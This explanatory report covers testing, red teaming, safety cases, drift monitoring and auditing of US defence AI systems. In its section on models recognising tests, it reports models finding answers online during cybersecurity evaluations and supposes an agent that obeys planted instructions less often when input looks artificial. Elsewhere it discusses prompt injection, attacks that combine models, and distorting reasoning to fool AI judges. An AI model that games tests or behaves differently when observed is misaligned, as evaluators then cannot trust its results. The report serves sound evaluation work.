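A medical exercise shows why retests need repeat runs. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to write difficult prompts. They ran 376 prompts once on each of four versions of ChatGPT and found 303 of the 1,504 responses (20%) inappropriate. On 81 prompts, the oldest version gave an acceptable answer and a newer one did not.

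Some of the updates probably did break something, but one response per prompt from each version is too few to tell how many of the 81 reversals the updates caused. If two versions are equally good and each fails any given prompt 20% of the time, chance alone would make 80% × 20% = 16% of prompts pass on the first version and fail on the second. Ten responses to each prompt would have given a much clearer answer.

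### Experts, crowds and automated attacks

A small expert team can find weaknesses that standard tests miss, as the rise from 11% to 81% showed. But experts are expensive and slow, so an army can't convene them for every new version of a model. Their knowledge can also be too narrow. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most red teamers employed by companies know little about law, history or languages. Similarly, a team of security engineers might quickly break the fuel agent but not notice that it plans for the wrong grade of diesel.

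A crowd brings more kinds of people and many more attempts, but the effort is very uneven. A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results Dziemian and colleagues report, so a large crowd may mainly be a way to find a few good attackers. Crowds are also hard to use on classified work because every participant needs clearance.

Automated red teaming uses software, often another language model, to write and send thousands of attacks. Developers can easily repeat it whenever they change the model. But the score can vary between sessions, so Srivastava and colleagues recommend a series of runs to get a rough estimate. They also cite a review of tests on 100 generative AI products, which concluded that automation widens coverage but human oversight remains essential.

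The Pentagon has favoured a mixture of crowdsourcing, automation and teams from several disciplines. *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025), a presentation by its chief of responsible AI, proposed these methods in response to fast-moving technology, a shortage of qualified staff and immature testing methods. For the fuel agent, experts could first find the main kinds of attack, and software could then generate variations and rerun them on every new version. Crowdsourcing among logistics staff would be most useful for finding honest mistakes, since they know which errors in a plan would matter.

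### The 2024 bias bounty

CDAO first tried crowdsourcing with the public. On 29 January 2024 it opened a "bias bounty", which paid people to find biased answers from an open-source chatbot. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reported that the bounty would run until 27 February with $24,000 in prizes. The companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran it, using a legal definition of bias under which a model is biased if its output disproportionately affects a group that federal law protects.

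This was the first of two planned bounties. MilitarySpot's *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024) names BiasBounty.AI as another partner in both. CDAO later referred to a bounty exercise in "the spring of 2024", which could mean the first, which closed in February, or the second.

The winner, a security researcher who blogs as securingdev, gives the fullest public account in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. According to this account, the first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for the prize round. Participants had to invent realistic military uses, such as choosing people for officer training. The winner found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to favour companies whose chief executives were men with English names.

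The scoring was less impressive. According to securingdev, the organisers had no agreed categories for findings and no clear guidelines on what counted as bias. They rejected some answers that stereotyped women because the model had used words such as "likely" or "may". They also threw out about a dozen findings they had already accepted, after the winner asked them to correct the priority. This is one participant's account, but that participant won the contest and so had less reason than most to complain about the judging.

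The model selected the same three people out of five ten times in a row, which the winner calculated would happen by chance less than 0.06% of the time. This is good evidence that the selection wasn't random, but not that it was biased, because a model that always chose the three best-qualified people would be just as consistent. To show bias, a tester has to swap details that shouldn't matter, such as names, and see whether the choice changes. The winner did move towards tests that varied one factor at a time.

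Craig Martell, who then led CDAO, said the results could "powerfully impact" the department's AI policy. CDAO does not appear to have published them, so outsiders have a winner's blog post but no official information on how many findings the organisers accepted, how serious they were, or whether anyone fixed them.

### The military-medicine test

CDAO ran the next exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, and military health bodies, using participants who knew the work. The Defense Health Agency dates it to autumn 2024, and the Pentagon announced the results on 2 January 2025. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reproduces the announcement.

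More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed services, the Defense Health Agency and the military's medical university. They compared three popular language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. They reported more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025) reports that the participants were volunteers and worked on fictional cases, which protected patients' privacy. A Pentagon spokesperson said that some findings involved demographic bias, but declined to say much more. The organisers sensibly hid the models' identities during the test to avoid prejudicing the evaluation, but the spokesperson didn't reveal them afterwards, so a hospital can't find out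 whether it uses one of the three models.

CDAO also promised a set of benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools, and a playbook to help other parts of the department run similar exercises. Nearly two years later, neither these products nor the exercise's findings appear to be public, though the department may be using them internally. The public information shows that military clinicians can find many possible faults when asked to look, but it doesn't show which model was safest or whether any was safe enough.

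### Why a count of findings is not a failure rate

The 800 findings come to about four per participant, but the failure rate cannot be estimated without the number of attempts. The models failed in roughly 20% of attempts if each participant made 20, and in about 2% if each made 200. Some of the findings may also be duplicates, or may turn out on inspection not to be faults.

Even when the number of attempts is public, the rate depends on which attempts people count:

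| Exercise | Faults | Counted against | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 8,648 | 271,588 attempts | 3.2% |
| The same competition | 8,648 | 67,634 entries sent for judging | 12.8% |
| Chang and colleagues | 303 | 1,504 responses | 20.1% |
| CDAO's medical test | More than 800 | Unknown | Unknown |

Competitors saw the agent's response before deciding whether to send it for judging, so they sent the promising ones. This makes 12.8% a poor measure of how often attacks work. People wrote the prompts behind the 20.1% figure to expose faults, so it doesn't measure the failure rate a doctor would see in ordinary use either.

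A low rate can still mean frequent failures. If a fault appears in 1% of independent attempts, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

If a fault appears in 1% of attempts, a tester who tries the same thing ten times has about a 90% chance of missing it. By the 3/n rule, the tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Real use soon involves more requests than any test. If each of GenAI.mil's three million intended users made one request a day, a fault that affected one request in a million would appear about three times a day.

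The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failure, which is often untrue. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times instead of once, the average share that succeeded at least once rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had worked 57% of the time, all five would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 tries, so some attacks must have kept failing. Testers should calculate the risk for each kind of attack separately rather than apply the formula to an average.

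### The Pentagon's request for an evaluation harness

Testers need software to repeat every attack hundreds of times on every new model. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", a system that runs the same tests on any model and scores and reports the results. The project is called MYSTIC DEPOT, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026).

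The request includes automated red teaming with adversarial prompts and attack patterns. The harness must simulate poor networks and run on unclassified systems, classified cloud systems and computers with no outside connection. Companies could also propose ways of writing benchmarks for government work, including protection against gaming, which produces high scores that don't reflect real ability. They had until 24 March to reply, 13 days after the request came out.

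Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* that the government wants to know whether people working with AI get better results than either people or AI alone. The harness should therefore let experts compare all three, and give decision-makers results they can understand and act on.

*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, argues that the Department of Defense lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. A shared harness would address this problem. The harness would also make the Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models less reckless, because testers could start on the first day.

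However, someone has to keep writing new attacks, as with CDAO's shared tools for image models. The memo suggests giving this work to the department's own AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, because outside vendors probably know less about classified threats and military missions. The March request shows what the government wanted to buy, but it is not evidence that such a system works.

### Users and setting

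Majumdar and colleagues think most AI red teaming is misdirected. Red teaming began in the military as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, but AI companies mostly use red teaming to find flaws in a finished model. Majumdar and colleagues want it to start before a system is built, by asking whether the job needs AI, and to continue until the system is retired. They also want teams to examine how users, software and organisations affect one another.

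Suppose 5% of the fuel agent's draft plans contain a serious error. Officers with time to check catch 80% of these, so 1% of plans go out with a serious error. Busy officers catch only 40%, so 3% do. If officers who plan by hand make serious errors in 2% of plans, the agent halves the error rate in a quiet week and raises it by half in a busy one. Testing the model alone would miss this difference, because its drafts have the same 5% error rate in both weeks.

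People can also trust a system too little. The policy memo describes DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, in which test pilots often overrode an autonomous aircraft too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Trust may also change as people get used to a system, so a one-day exercise could mismeasure it. In *From Hype to Reality*, Lynch and Niss followed one airman's use of language models for three months. A study of one person can't establish a failure rate, but one of that length could reveal habits that a short test would miss.

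Testing models on their own is still worthwhile because the tests are cheap, software can repeat them thousands of times, and they help developers find the cause of a fault. Testing whole systems takes officers away from their jobs, and a trial with 20 officers will rarely detect a difference between rates of 1% and 3%. Majumdar and colleagues accept that their approach needs tools that don't yet exist and that methods from cybersecurity may not carry over to AI. A sensible compromise is to use model tests to find the likely errors, then plant those errors in plans and see how many the officers catch. This is much faster than waiting for errors to occur.

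The Pentagon has begun to involve real users in choosing models. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that experienced users in five theatre commands were helping test models, including some from OpenAI and Google, on a platform separate from Maven. These "power users" offer valuable views, but they know how to word a request and when to doubt an answer, so a trial that included beginners would be a better guide to what happens when the model reaches everyone.

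Simulated operations could bring tests closer to wartime conditions. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports 54 benchmarking studies on language models in 2022 and 8,208 in 2025, but calls for many more that suit military uses. It warns that without them, the Pentagon may build a force that "simply makes bad decisions faster".

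For the fuel agent, testers could write a fictional week of fighting in which units move and bridges close. They would run the agent through this scenario 50 times, give the same scenario to several logistics officers, and compare how many units ran out of fuel. They should also reword the orders between runs, in case the agent's choices depend on phrasing.

This works quite well for fuel because the outcome is measurable. An agent that advised on whether to retaliate for an attack would be much harder to score, since experienced officers might disagree about the right answer. A test could show that the agent recommended force more often than the officers did, or that its advice changed from run to run. Neither result would prove that the agent was wrong, although advice that changes at random is hard to defend. The officers' own choices may also differ from those they would make in war,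 because nobody dies in a simulation.

### When a model recognises a test

An agent can also score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. Hamin and Edelman discuss this problem in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for CAISI. In a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and one case with OpenAI's o3. Testers can block internet access or search the logs for such shortcuts. The fuel agent should not be able to find last year's exercise and its model solution in the army's files.

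Testing is harder if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Invented units with tidy names, round numbers and an unusually short inbox could all reveal a test. Suppose the fuel agent obeys planted instructions in 2% of real messages but in only 0.1% of messages that look artificial. A test with 1,000 artificial-looking messages would produce about one failure, whereas 1,000 real messages would produce about 20.

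Tests before fielding are still useful when an agent can recognise them, because recognition mainly makes good results less reliable. If the agent strands a unit during an exercise, the army has found a fault that it needs to fix, but after a pass it has to ask how closely the exercise resembled ordinary work.

To check whether an artificial setting affects a model's behaviour, testers could write the same attack in an obviously artificial message and in a realistic one, run each several hundred times, and compare the failure rates. A clear difference would suggest that the setting matters, though the realistic message might simply be harder to handle. Testers could also mix test messages with genuine ones on a copy of the live system and ask officers to pick out the tests. If the officers can do so easily, the model may be able to as well.

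None of these checks can prove that a model never recognises a test, since it may respond to cues that people overlook. The most realistic messages are likely to be classified, which limits who can use them. The army could start by using the fuel agent in a few units, keep the officer's approval compulsory, and have someone each week compare a random sample of real plans with the test results.

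## Building a safety case and keeping it valid

When an official decides whether to field the vehicle detector, the army already has a data card, a model card and the results of several kinds of test. The official still needs a reason to believe that those results will hold on operations. A safety case sets out that reason in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. American defence writers usually call it an assurance case.

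### Claims, evidence and argument

A safety case has three parts:

- Claims are statements about what the system must do to be acceptable, such as "the detector finds at least 90% of vehicles in summer".
- Evidence is what people have observed about the system, including test scores, card entries and logs.
- The argument explains why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in service.

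*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a safety case's claims, evidence or argument are missing or weak. Claims without evidence produce unfounded confidence. Evidence without claims comes from unfocused testing, which can satisfy the rules without helping anyone decide. A case with claims and evidence but no sound argument creates "the appearance of assurance", because nobody has checked whether the claims follow from the evidence.

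The argument is also the easiest part to leave out. A tester who measures recall of 94% has evidence only about the video used in the test. To extend that result to next month's patrols, someone has to argue that the camera will be the same, the weather will be similar and the enemy's vehicles will look like those in the tests.

### A fragment for the vehicle detector

A full safety case for the detector would cover the radio link, the analysts and the security of the model. The fragment below supports a single claim about version 2. The model card for that version lists recall of 95% in temperate scenes and 65% in snow. Testers have since filmed 300 temperate scenes of their own, each with one vehicle, and the detector found 282 of the vehicles, or 94%.

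| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | From April to September, version 2 finds at least 90% of the enemy armoured vehicles that the drone's daylight camera films in the northern sector |
| Card entry | Recall of 95% on 900 temperate scenes, with an alarm threshold of 0.5 |
| Independent test | 282 of 300 vehicles found, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 96% |
| Assumption linking test to field | Enemy vehicles look to the camera much like the test vehicles, which stood uncovered |
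| Remaining doubt | Every test vehicle came from the army's own fleet, and nobody has tested camouflage |
| Expiry | 30 September, or earlier if snow falls, the developer retrains the model, the army changes the camera or a patrol reports vehicles under nets |

The claim is limited to one version, one camera, one sector and six months. A claim that the detector works all year would contradict the snow result on its model card.

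The claim also depends on the number of scenes tested. With 100 scenes instead of 300, the same recall would have put the lower end of the interval at about 87%, too low to support the claim.

An expiry condition works only if somebody watches for it, so the safety case should name who will check for snow and read the patrol reports, and who can withdraw the detector.

### How one false assumption defeats the claim

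Suppose enemy crews put camouflage nets over 40% of their vehicles, and the detector finds only half of the covered ones. Recall in the sector becomes:

60% × 94% + 40% × 50% = 56.4% + 20% = 76.4%

The claim is now false, although the card and the test report are accurate. Testing 3,000 uncovered vehicles instead of 300 would only have given the testers a more precise estimate of a figure that no longer applied.

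It doesn't take many nets to do this. Recall drops below 90% once about one vehicle in 11 is covered.

The army can repair the case by testing the detector on vehicles under nets. If the results are poor, it can narrow the claim to uncovered vehicles and have analysts search for covered ones themselves. The official may then decide that a detector with this limit isn't worth fielding.

A safety case with many assumptions can fail even when each one looks sound. If a claim depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%. An official who approved the assumptions one at a time could easily miss this.

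### What claims add to a checklist

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes organising the approval of American defence AI around claims. Most of the team work at CDAO, and the others at MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. Under the framework, every system has the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers break this into smaller claims for their own system.

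Building and maintaining a safety case has three phases. In the first, developers describe the system and its foreseeable misuse, write the claims, and decide what evidence each claim needs and who will review it. In the second, they assess the system, fix faults, check the fixes and add the results to the case until reviewers accept it. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in service, its users and managers monitor it, control changes, and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unexpected risk.

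Kapusta and colleagues want to catch faults that separate specialist reviews miss. In one of their examples, a security team tests a robot for familiar software vulnerabilities and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable, but neither checks whether a printed pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously. Anyone who had to support the claim that the robot won't hurt bystanders would need evidence from both teams, and would be more likely to notice the missing check.

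The framework could also save time. Developers now sometimes repeat tests, or write slightly different reports on the same test, to satisfy different offices. These offices also use different terms. Security staff talk about threats and exploits, while safety engineers talk about hazards and mishaps. A single case would let them all use the same evidence.

Kapusta and colleagues leave the methods, the roles and the acceptable level of risk to each programme, and they accept that practical use needs more detail. They consider a system "assured" once the relevant people have enough confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. This definition of success is weaker than it looks, because people can be confident in a bad argument.

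### Eight assumptions that AI agents weaken

It is harder to argue from test results that a system will be safe in service when the system is an AI agent. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence current test methods could justify in agents like these, which support command and control (directing forces on a mission).

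The researchers screened 26 documents on testing, assurance or certification, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if its source gave enough detail to identify what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. For each method, they identified what testers must assume about the system. They also held a dozen interviews with people in operational testing, defence acquisition, AI evaluation and military AI policy.

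This produced eight assumptions in four groups, and agents weaken all of them.

| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | The agent devises its own sequences of steps, and similar-looking actions can have very different results |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
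| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are fixed before fielding | The set can grow after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process | Small early differences carry forward, and memory can link one trial to the next |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour without any change to the software |
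| Stability | The goal stays the same | The agent may reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts that worked in separate tests will work together | One agent's free text becomes another agent's input |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | The agent can act faster, and on more matters, than one person can follow |

Richard and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a shared picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. It draws on radar, airborne surveillance, submarine sensors and allied reports, and carries the picture over from one watch to the next. If testers change the conditions of a trial, the agent may consult different sensors. The testers then can't easily tell whether a worse picture came from the new conditions or from the agent's choice of sources.

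At the end of a watch, the agent passes on its own inferences along with the observations, without marking which is which. The incoming officer can't tell them apart and so can't judge how far to trust the picture. The stored inferences also affect what the agent does next, although they did not exist when testers examined it. Because nobody has changed the software, the configuration records still match the system that passed its tests, and nothing prompts a retest.

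Adding up separate test results can badly understate the risk of a combined system. In an experiment cited by Richard and colleagues, two language models each complied with fewer than 3% of harmful requests when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe results 43% of the time. The experiment did not involve a military system.

Richard and colleagues conclude that agents mainly undermine the argument in a safety case and leave its claims and evidence intact. A programme could run every required test and report the results honestly, yet still have little basis for predicting how its agent will behave in service.

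Designers can restore some of the assumptions. The army could give its fuel-planning agent a fixed list of tools and clear its memory every morning, and its test results would then go out of date more like the vehicle detector's. But the agent would forget that a bridge closed yesterday unless someone mentioned it again in today's messages. Clearing the naval agent's memory would disrupt its work more, because carrying the picture from watch to watch is part of its job.

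### The claims that might still be supported

Richard and colleagues judge that the public record can't support a broad claim about how a whole agentic system will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that they think could be supported if the methods for testing them mature.

| Narrower claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a limited role and context | Scenarios sampled from a declared set of conditions, as for self-driving cars | Battlefield conditions are harder to list than roads and weather |
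| Testers can spot a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Checks on every step and tool call | Labelling steps is slow, and AI judges are unreliable |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before the agent takes them | Written rules that block forbidden tool calls | Mission goals are often too vague to turn into rules |
| Testers can separate real change from ordinary variation | Many runs from the same starting point | A steady average can hide unstable behaviour on some tasks |
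| Testers can trace a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and deliberate changes to memory | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Operators can correct stored information in time | Tests that withdraw a fact and look for surviving copies | Harm may occur before every copy changes |
| Testers can measure how a group of agents departs from its members' results | The same scenarios with different arrangements of agents | The number of arrangements grows quickly |
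| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Standards for these messages are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure and the spread of an error | Planted faults | Checks at each handover can miss well-formed but wrong content |
| Testers can detect new behaviour in the group | Continuous monitoring | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

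The difficulties in the last column are serious. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and this raised an AI judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They therefore prefer to use such judges for exploring and sorting results, not for certification. They also report that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Testers can't attribute an improvement to a design if repeating the same run changes the result by more than the improvement.

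Some of the evidence can only be gathered once the system is in service, so officials have to keep renewing their approval. Where nobody can produce the evidence, Richard and colleagues want the remaining doubt to have an expiry condition and a named owner, much like the last line of the detector's fragment.

The study has several acknowledged limits. It relies on public documents, so classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps, and formal guidance can miss what skilled testers do in practice. The researchers ran no experiments and mostly inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods. Many of the proposed remedies come from other fields or early papers, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The researchers also chose their interviewees through personal relationships, so the interviewees are more likely to share their outlook.

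The biggest omission is supervisability, which Richard and colleagues identify as a problem but largely leave to later research because solving it requires studies of human operators and a stable baseline for comparison. Governments rely heavily on human oversight when they promise that military agents will be safe, so a safety case needs evidence of supervisability most. For now, the study is better used as a list of questions for a programme than as proof that any particular agent is unsafe.

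### How evidence ages

A safety case relies on tests of a system done on particular days. Several kinds of change can make those tests a poor guide to how the system behaves later.

| Change | Example | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The developer retrains the detector on winter video | All the earlier tests, plus new ones in snow |
| New theatre | The unit moves from farmland to desert | Recall and false alarms on local video |
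| Changed sensor | The army fits an infrared camera | Nearly everything measured with the old camera |
| Stored memory | The fuel agent has three months of its own notes | A comparison with a copy that has no notes |

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing covers the first three fairly well. A programme's test strategy must identify which measures will need re-evaluation as the system and the threat change, for example because of new sensors or data feeds. Test plans must state when and how often developers train the model, track versions of the data and the model, and relate changes in performance to earlier tests. Programme managers must also consider whether they can build data pipelines to update the model as missions change.

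The manual excludes generative AI, so these duties don't cover the fuel agent, even though its evidence could become outdated fastest. Richard and colleagues describe a method that would help. The army keeps a frozen copy of the approved agent and periodically gives it a sample of the messages the fielded agent receives. If the frozen copy would send 20,000 litres to a unit and the fielded agent sends 12,000, an officer has to find out whether the fielded agent's notes contain useful knowledge or an error.

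### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a system's input data or behaviour. The manual requires test organisations to make it possible to detect drift promptly but doesn't prescribe a method.

A simple method is the population stability index, which banks use to check whether the customers applying for credit still resemble those on whom they built a model. For the vehicle detector, testers could sort images by brightness into three bands and compare this week's shares with those from the test flights. For each band, they calculate:

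(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is the sum over all the bands.

| Brightness | Test flights | This week | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Medium | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Bright | 20% | 50% | 0.275 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.418 |

An index of zero means the shares are identical. Banks often treat anything above 0.25 as a large change, so 0.418 would justify a closer look. The analysts might find that snow has fallen. But an army should set its own threshold by calculating the index for many ordinary weeks. In a week with only one or two flights, the index could be high by chance, because images from the same flight are taken in the same light.

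The index can be calculated without labelling any images, but it can't identify the cause of a change, and it detects changes only in the properties it measures. If the enemy covered every vehicle with a net, average brightness would barely change and the index would stay close to zero while recall fell sharply. The unit therefore also needs analysts to search a random sample of images in which the detector drew no boxes.

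If the army compares each week only with the week before, a slow change may never cross the threshold. Richard and colleagues warn that monitors with adaptive baselines can miss slow deterioration in this way, and recommend keeping a fixed baseline as well.

They also find that methods for monitoring data are more mature than methods for monitoring what agents do. Applying the same arithmetic to tool calls instead of brightness could help. If road reports used to make up 40% of the fuel agent's calls and now make up 15%, somebody should ask why, even if its plans still look sensible.

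### Regression tests

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether anything has become worse. The manual requires testers to automate regression testing as far as possible.

Totals can mislead here too. Version 2 of the detector found 282 of the testers' 300 vehicles. Suppose version 3 finds 285, and a vehicle-by-vehicle comparison shows that it finds 15 vehicles version 2 missed but misses 12 that version 2 found. If ten of those 12 stood in woodland, the new version may be worse for a unit that operates among trees. Testers should check this with new woodland scenes before they approve version 3.

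Even 100 runs of an agent may be too few to tell whether an update has made it worse. If the fuel agent produced a sound plan in 96 of 100 runs before an update and 90 of 100 afterwards, chance could explain the drop. Testers would need more runs before they blamed the update or dismissed the difference.

Frequent updates also require more testing. If a unit relies on 300 failure-free trials under the 3/n rule and the developer retrains the system every month, testers need to run 3,600 trials a year.

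### When the rules call for a retest

The manual requires a plan for spotting changes in design or environment, and each programme must choose its own triggers for retesting. One manager could order a retest whenever the drift index passes 0.15, while another waits for a complaint from a unit.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, found a similar gap in the Pentagon's guidance on buying software. They took an invented AI targeting system through the planning stage and rated how clearly the documents would guide its managers. The documents gave explicit guidance on testing but only partial guidance on drift detection, retraining triggers and performance thresholds. A single analyst made all the ratings, and the paper's list of documents omits the operational testing manual. Including the manual would have raised the rating for triggers,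 which it makes compulsory, but it doesn't supply any thresholds.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires programmes to retest a weapon if they change it after its initial operational tests, using regression tests to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. The directive doesn't apply to the vehicle detector, which has no link to a weapon, but it could if the army later connected the detector's bounding boxes to a missile's guidance.

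A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The last update was in January 2023, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes. The deadline passed in early September and no new version appears to be public, so programmes should check for a newer version before relying on the 2023 text.

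Some changes don't need a full retest. Richard and colleagues borrow an approach used for medical devices, in which a plan authorises a limited range of changes in advance. The army could approve retraining on more summer video as long as the new version passes its regression tests, and require a full review for a new camera or theatre. This would serve the Pentagon's push for faster fielding better than skipping the tests would.

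### Returning to an earlier version

If an update goes wrong, a unit may want to go back to the previous version, and the manual has testers support this. Going back is harder than keeping an old model file. Lugo and Davis point out that the software guidance doesn't clearly require a record for each release that links the data, training settings, model, software and deployed configuration. Without that record, a programme may not be able to restore a combination it knows works.

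The old version's safety case may also have expired. If version 3 fails in December and the army restores version 2, analysts get a detector with recall of 65% in snow. It may be safer to turn off the detector's boxes and have analysts search the whole image until the developer repairs version 3.

If an agent has stored a false report about a bridge, restoring last month's copy of its memory removes that report, but also every true report received since then. The false report may also remain in a summary or in the memory of another agent that received it. Operators therefore need to test whether they can remove a single piece of information everywhere it is stored, as well as restore the whole system.

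After any update or return to an old version, someone has to make sure the cards match the system in use and review the claims that depend on the changed entries. This is quick if the safety case lists which entries support each claim. If a new test lowered the detector's recorded temperate recall from 95% to 88%, staff could see at once that the summer claim needed review.

### The objection that safety cases justify decisions already made

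The team that writes a safety case usually wants its system approved, and may look mainly for evidence in its favour. One example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and had treated the case as paperwork.

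The framework that Kapusta and colleagues propose doesn't fully guard against this. Under it, developers repeat the second phase until reviewers accept the top-level claim, and there is no separate step for abandoning a system. Repetition is useful if developers improve the system each time, but they could instead improve only the wording of the safety case.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that a written argument exposes its weakest step. Kapusta and colleagues make transparency one of their main principles, so that testers, operators and senior officials can see how developers justify a claim and what data they used. In the detector's fragment, the assumption about uncovered vehicles has its own line. An intelligence officer who knows nothing about machine learning could read it and object that enemy crews use nets. The same officer would find little to question in a report that gave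 only the detector's recall, 94%.

This reply is convincing only if the officer reads the case before the decision and someone has to answer the objection. The Nimrod had been flying for decades when its safety case was written, so a finding that it was unsafe would have been very inconvenient. An army can reduce the same pressure to find a system safe by setting the claims, pass marks and expiry conditions before testing starts, and by paying someone outside the programme to look for flaws in the argument.

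Neither Kapusta and colleagues nor Richard and colleagues tested their proposals on a real programme, so support for safety cases in military AI rests mostly on reasoning. An army could gather better evidence by recording how often a safety case leads an official to restrict, delay or refuse a system. If that never happened over several years and dozens of systems, the objection would probably be right.

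## How an audit of a defence AI system is carried out

Auditors can check whether the evidence in a safety case is genuine and whether units use the system as assumed in the case.

### What auditors examine, and who they are

Audits differ mainly in what they examine.

| What auditors examine | Example question about the vehicle detector | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Does version 2 find 95% of vehicles in temperate scenes, as its card states? | Operational test agencies, outside firms |
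| The fielded system | Do analysts check the boxes, and does every ground station run the approved version? | Operational test agencies, inspectors general |
| The programme | Did anyone budget for winter tests? | Inspectors general, GAO |
| Lawfulness | Could the army lawfully let the boxes guide a missile? | Military and government lawyers |

A good result in one kind of audit is weak evidence of a good result in the others. For example, a programme can keep excellent records, including which version of a detector each unit is running, even if that detector misses half its targets.

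Auditors also differ in how independent they are. A programme's own reviewers know the system well and can start at once, but they answer to the manager whose work they are reviewing. Operational test agencies are outside the programme but belong to the armed service that wants the system. Lawyers who review weapons are usually in a similar position.

The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary can stop an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence, though Congress then learns of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is outside the department and works mostly on requests from Congress, so its reports may arrive long after a system enters service.

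An outside firm's independence depends mainly on who pays it and who may publish its report. If the developer can suppress the report, the firm is less independent than a test agency.

### GAO's criteria

Auditors need criteria before they collect any evidence. The best-known American set is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework*, published in 2021, which covers federal bodies in general. GAO drew on 34 interviews, 68 publications and a forum of 23 experts, and kept only practices described as important in at least two independent sources. This left 31 practices under four principles. For each practice, GAO suggests questions to ask, documents to review and people to interview.

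| Principle | Sample question, reworded | Evidence that answers it | A worrying answer for the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (9 practices) | Who is responsible at each stage, and do they know it? | Organisation charts, written delegations, interviews | Nobody can say who may withdraw the detector when snow falls |
| Data (8) | How did the developer separate training and test data, and do they represent operations? | Data records and samples of the data | Both sets contain frames from the same flights |
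| Performance (9) | What tests has the body run to find errors and limits? | Test methods, raw results and the model itself | The programme has only an average for recall |
| Monitoring (5) | Has the body set an acceptable range for drift, based on risk? | Monitoring plans, statistical tests, change logs | A unit calculates a drift index every week, but nobody has set a threshold |

GAO also wants auditors to ask whether the AI does the job better than the conventional method. For the detector, that means comparing analysts who use it with analysts who search the video unaided.

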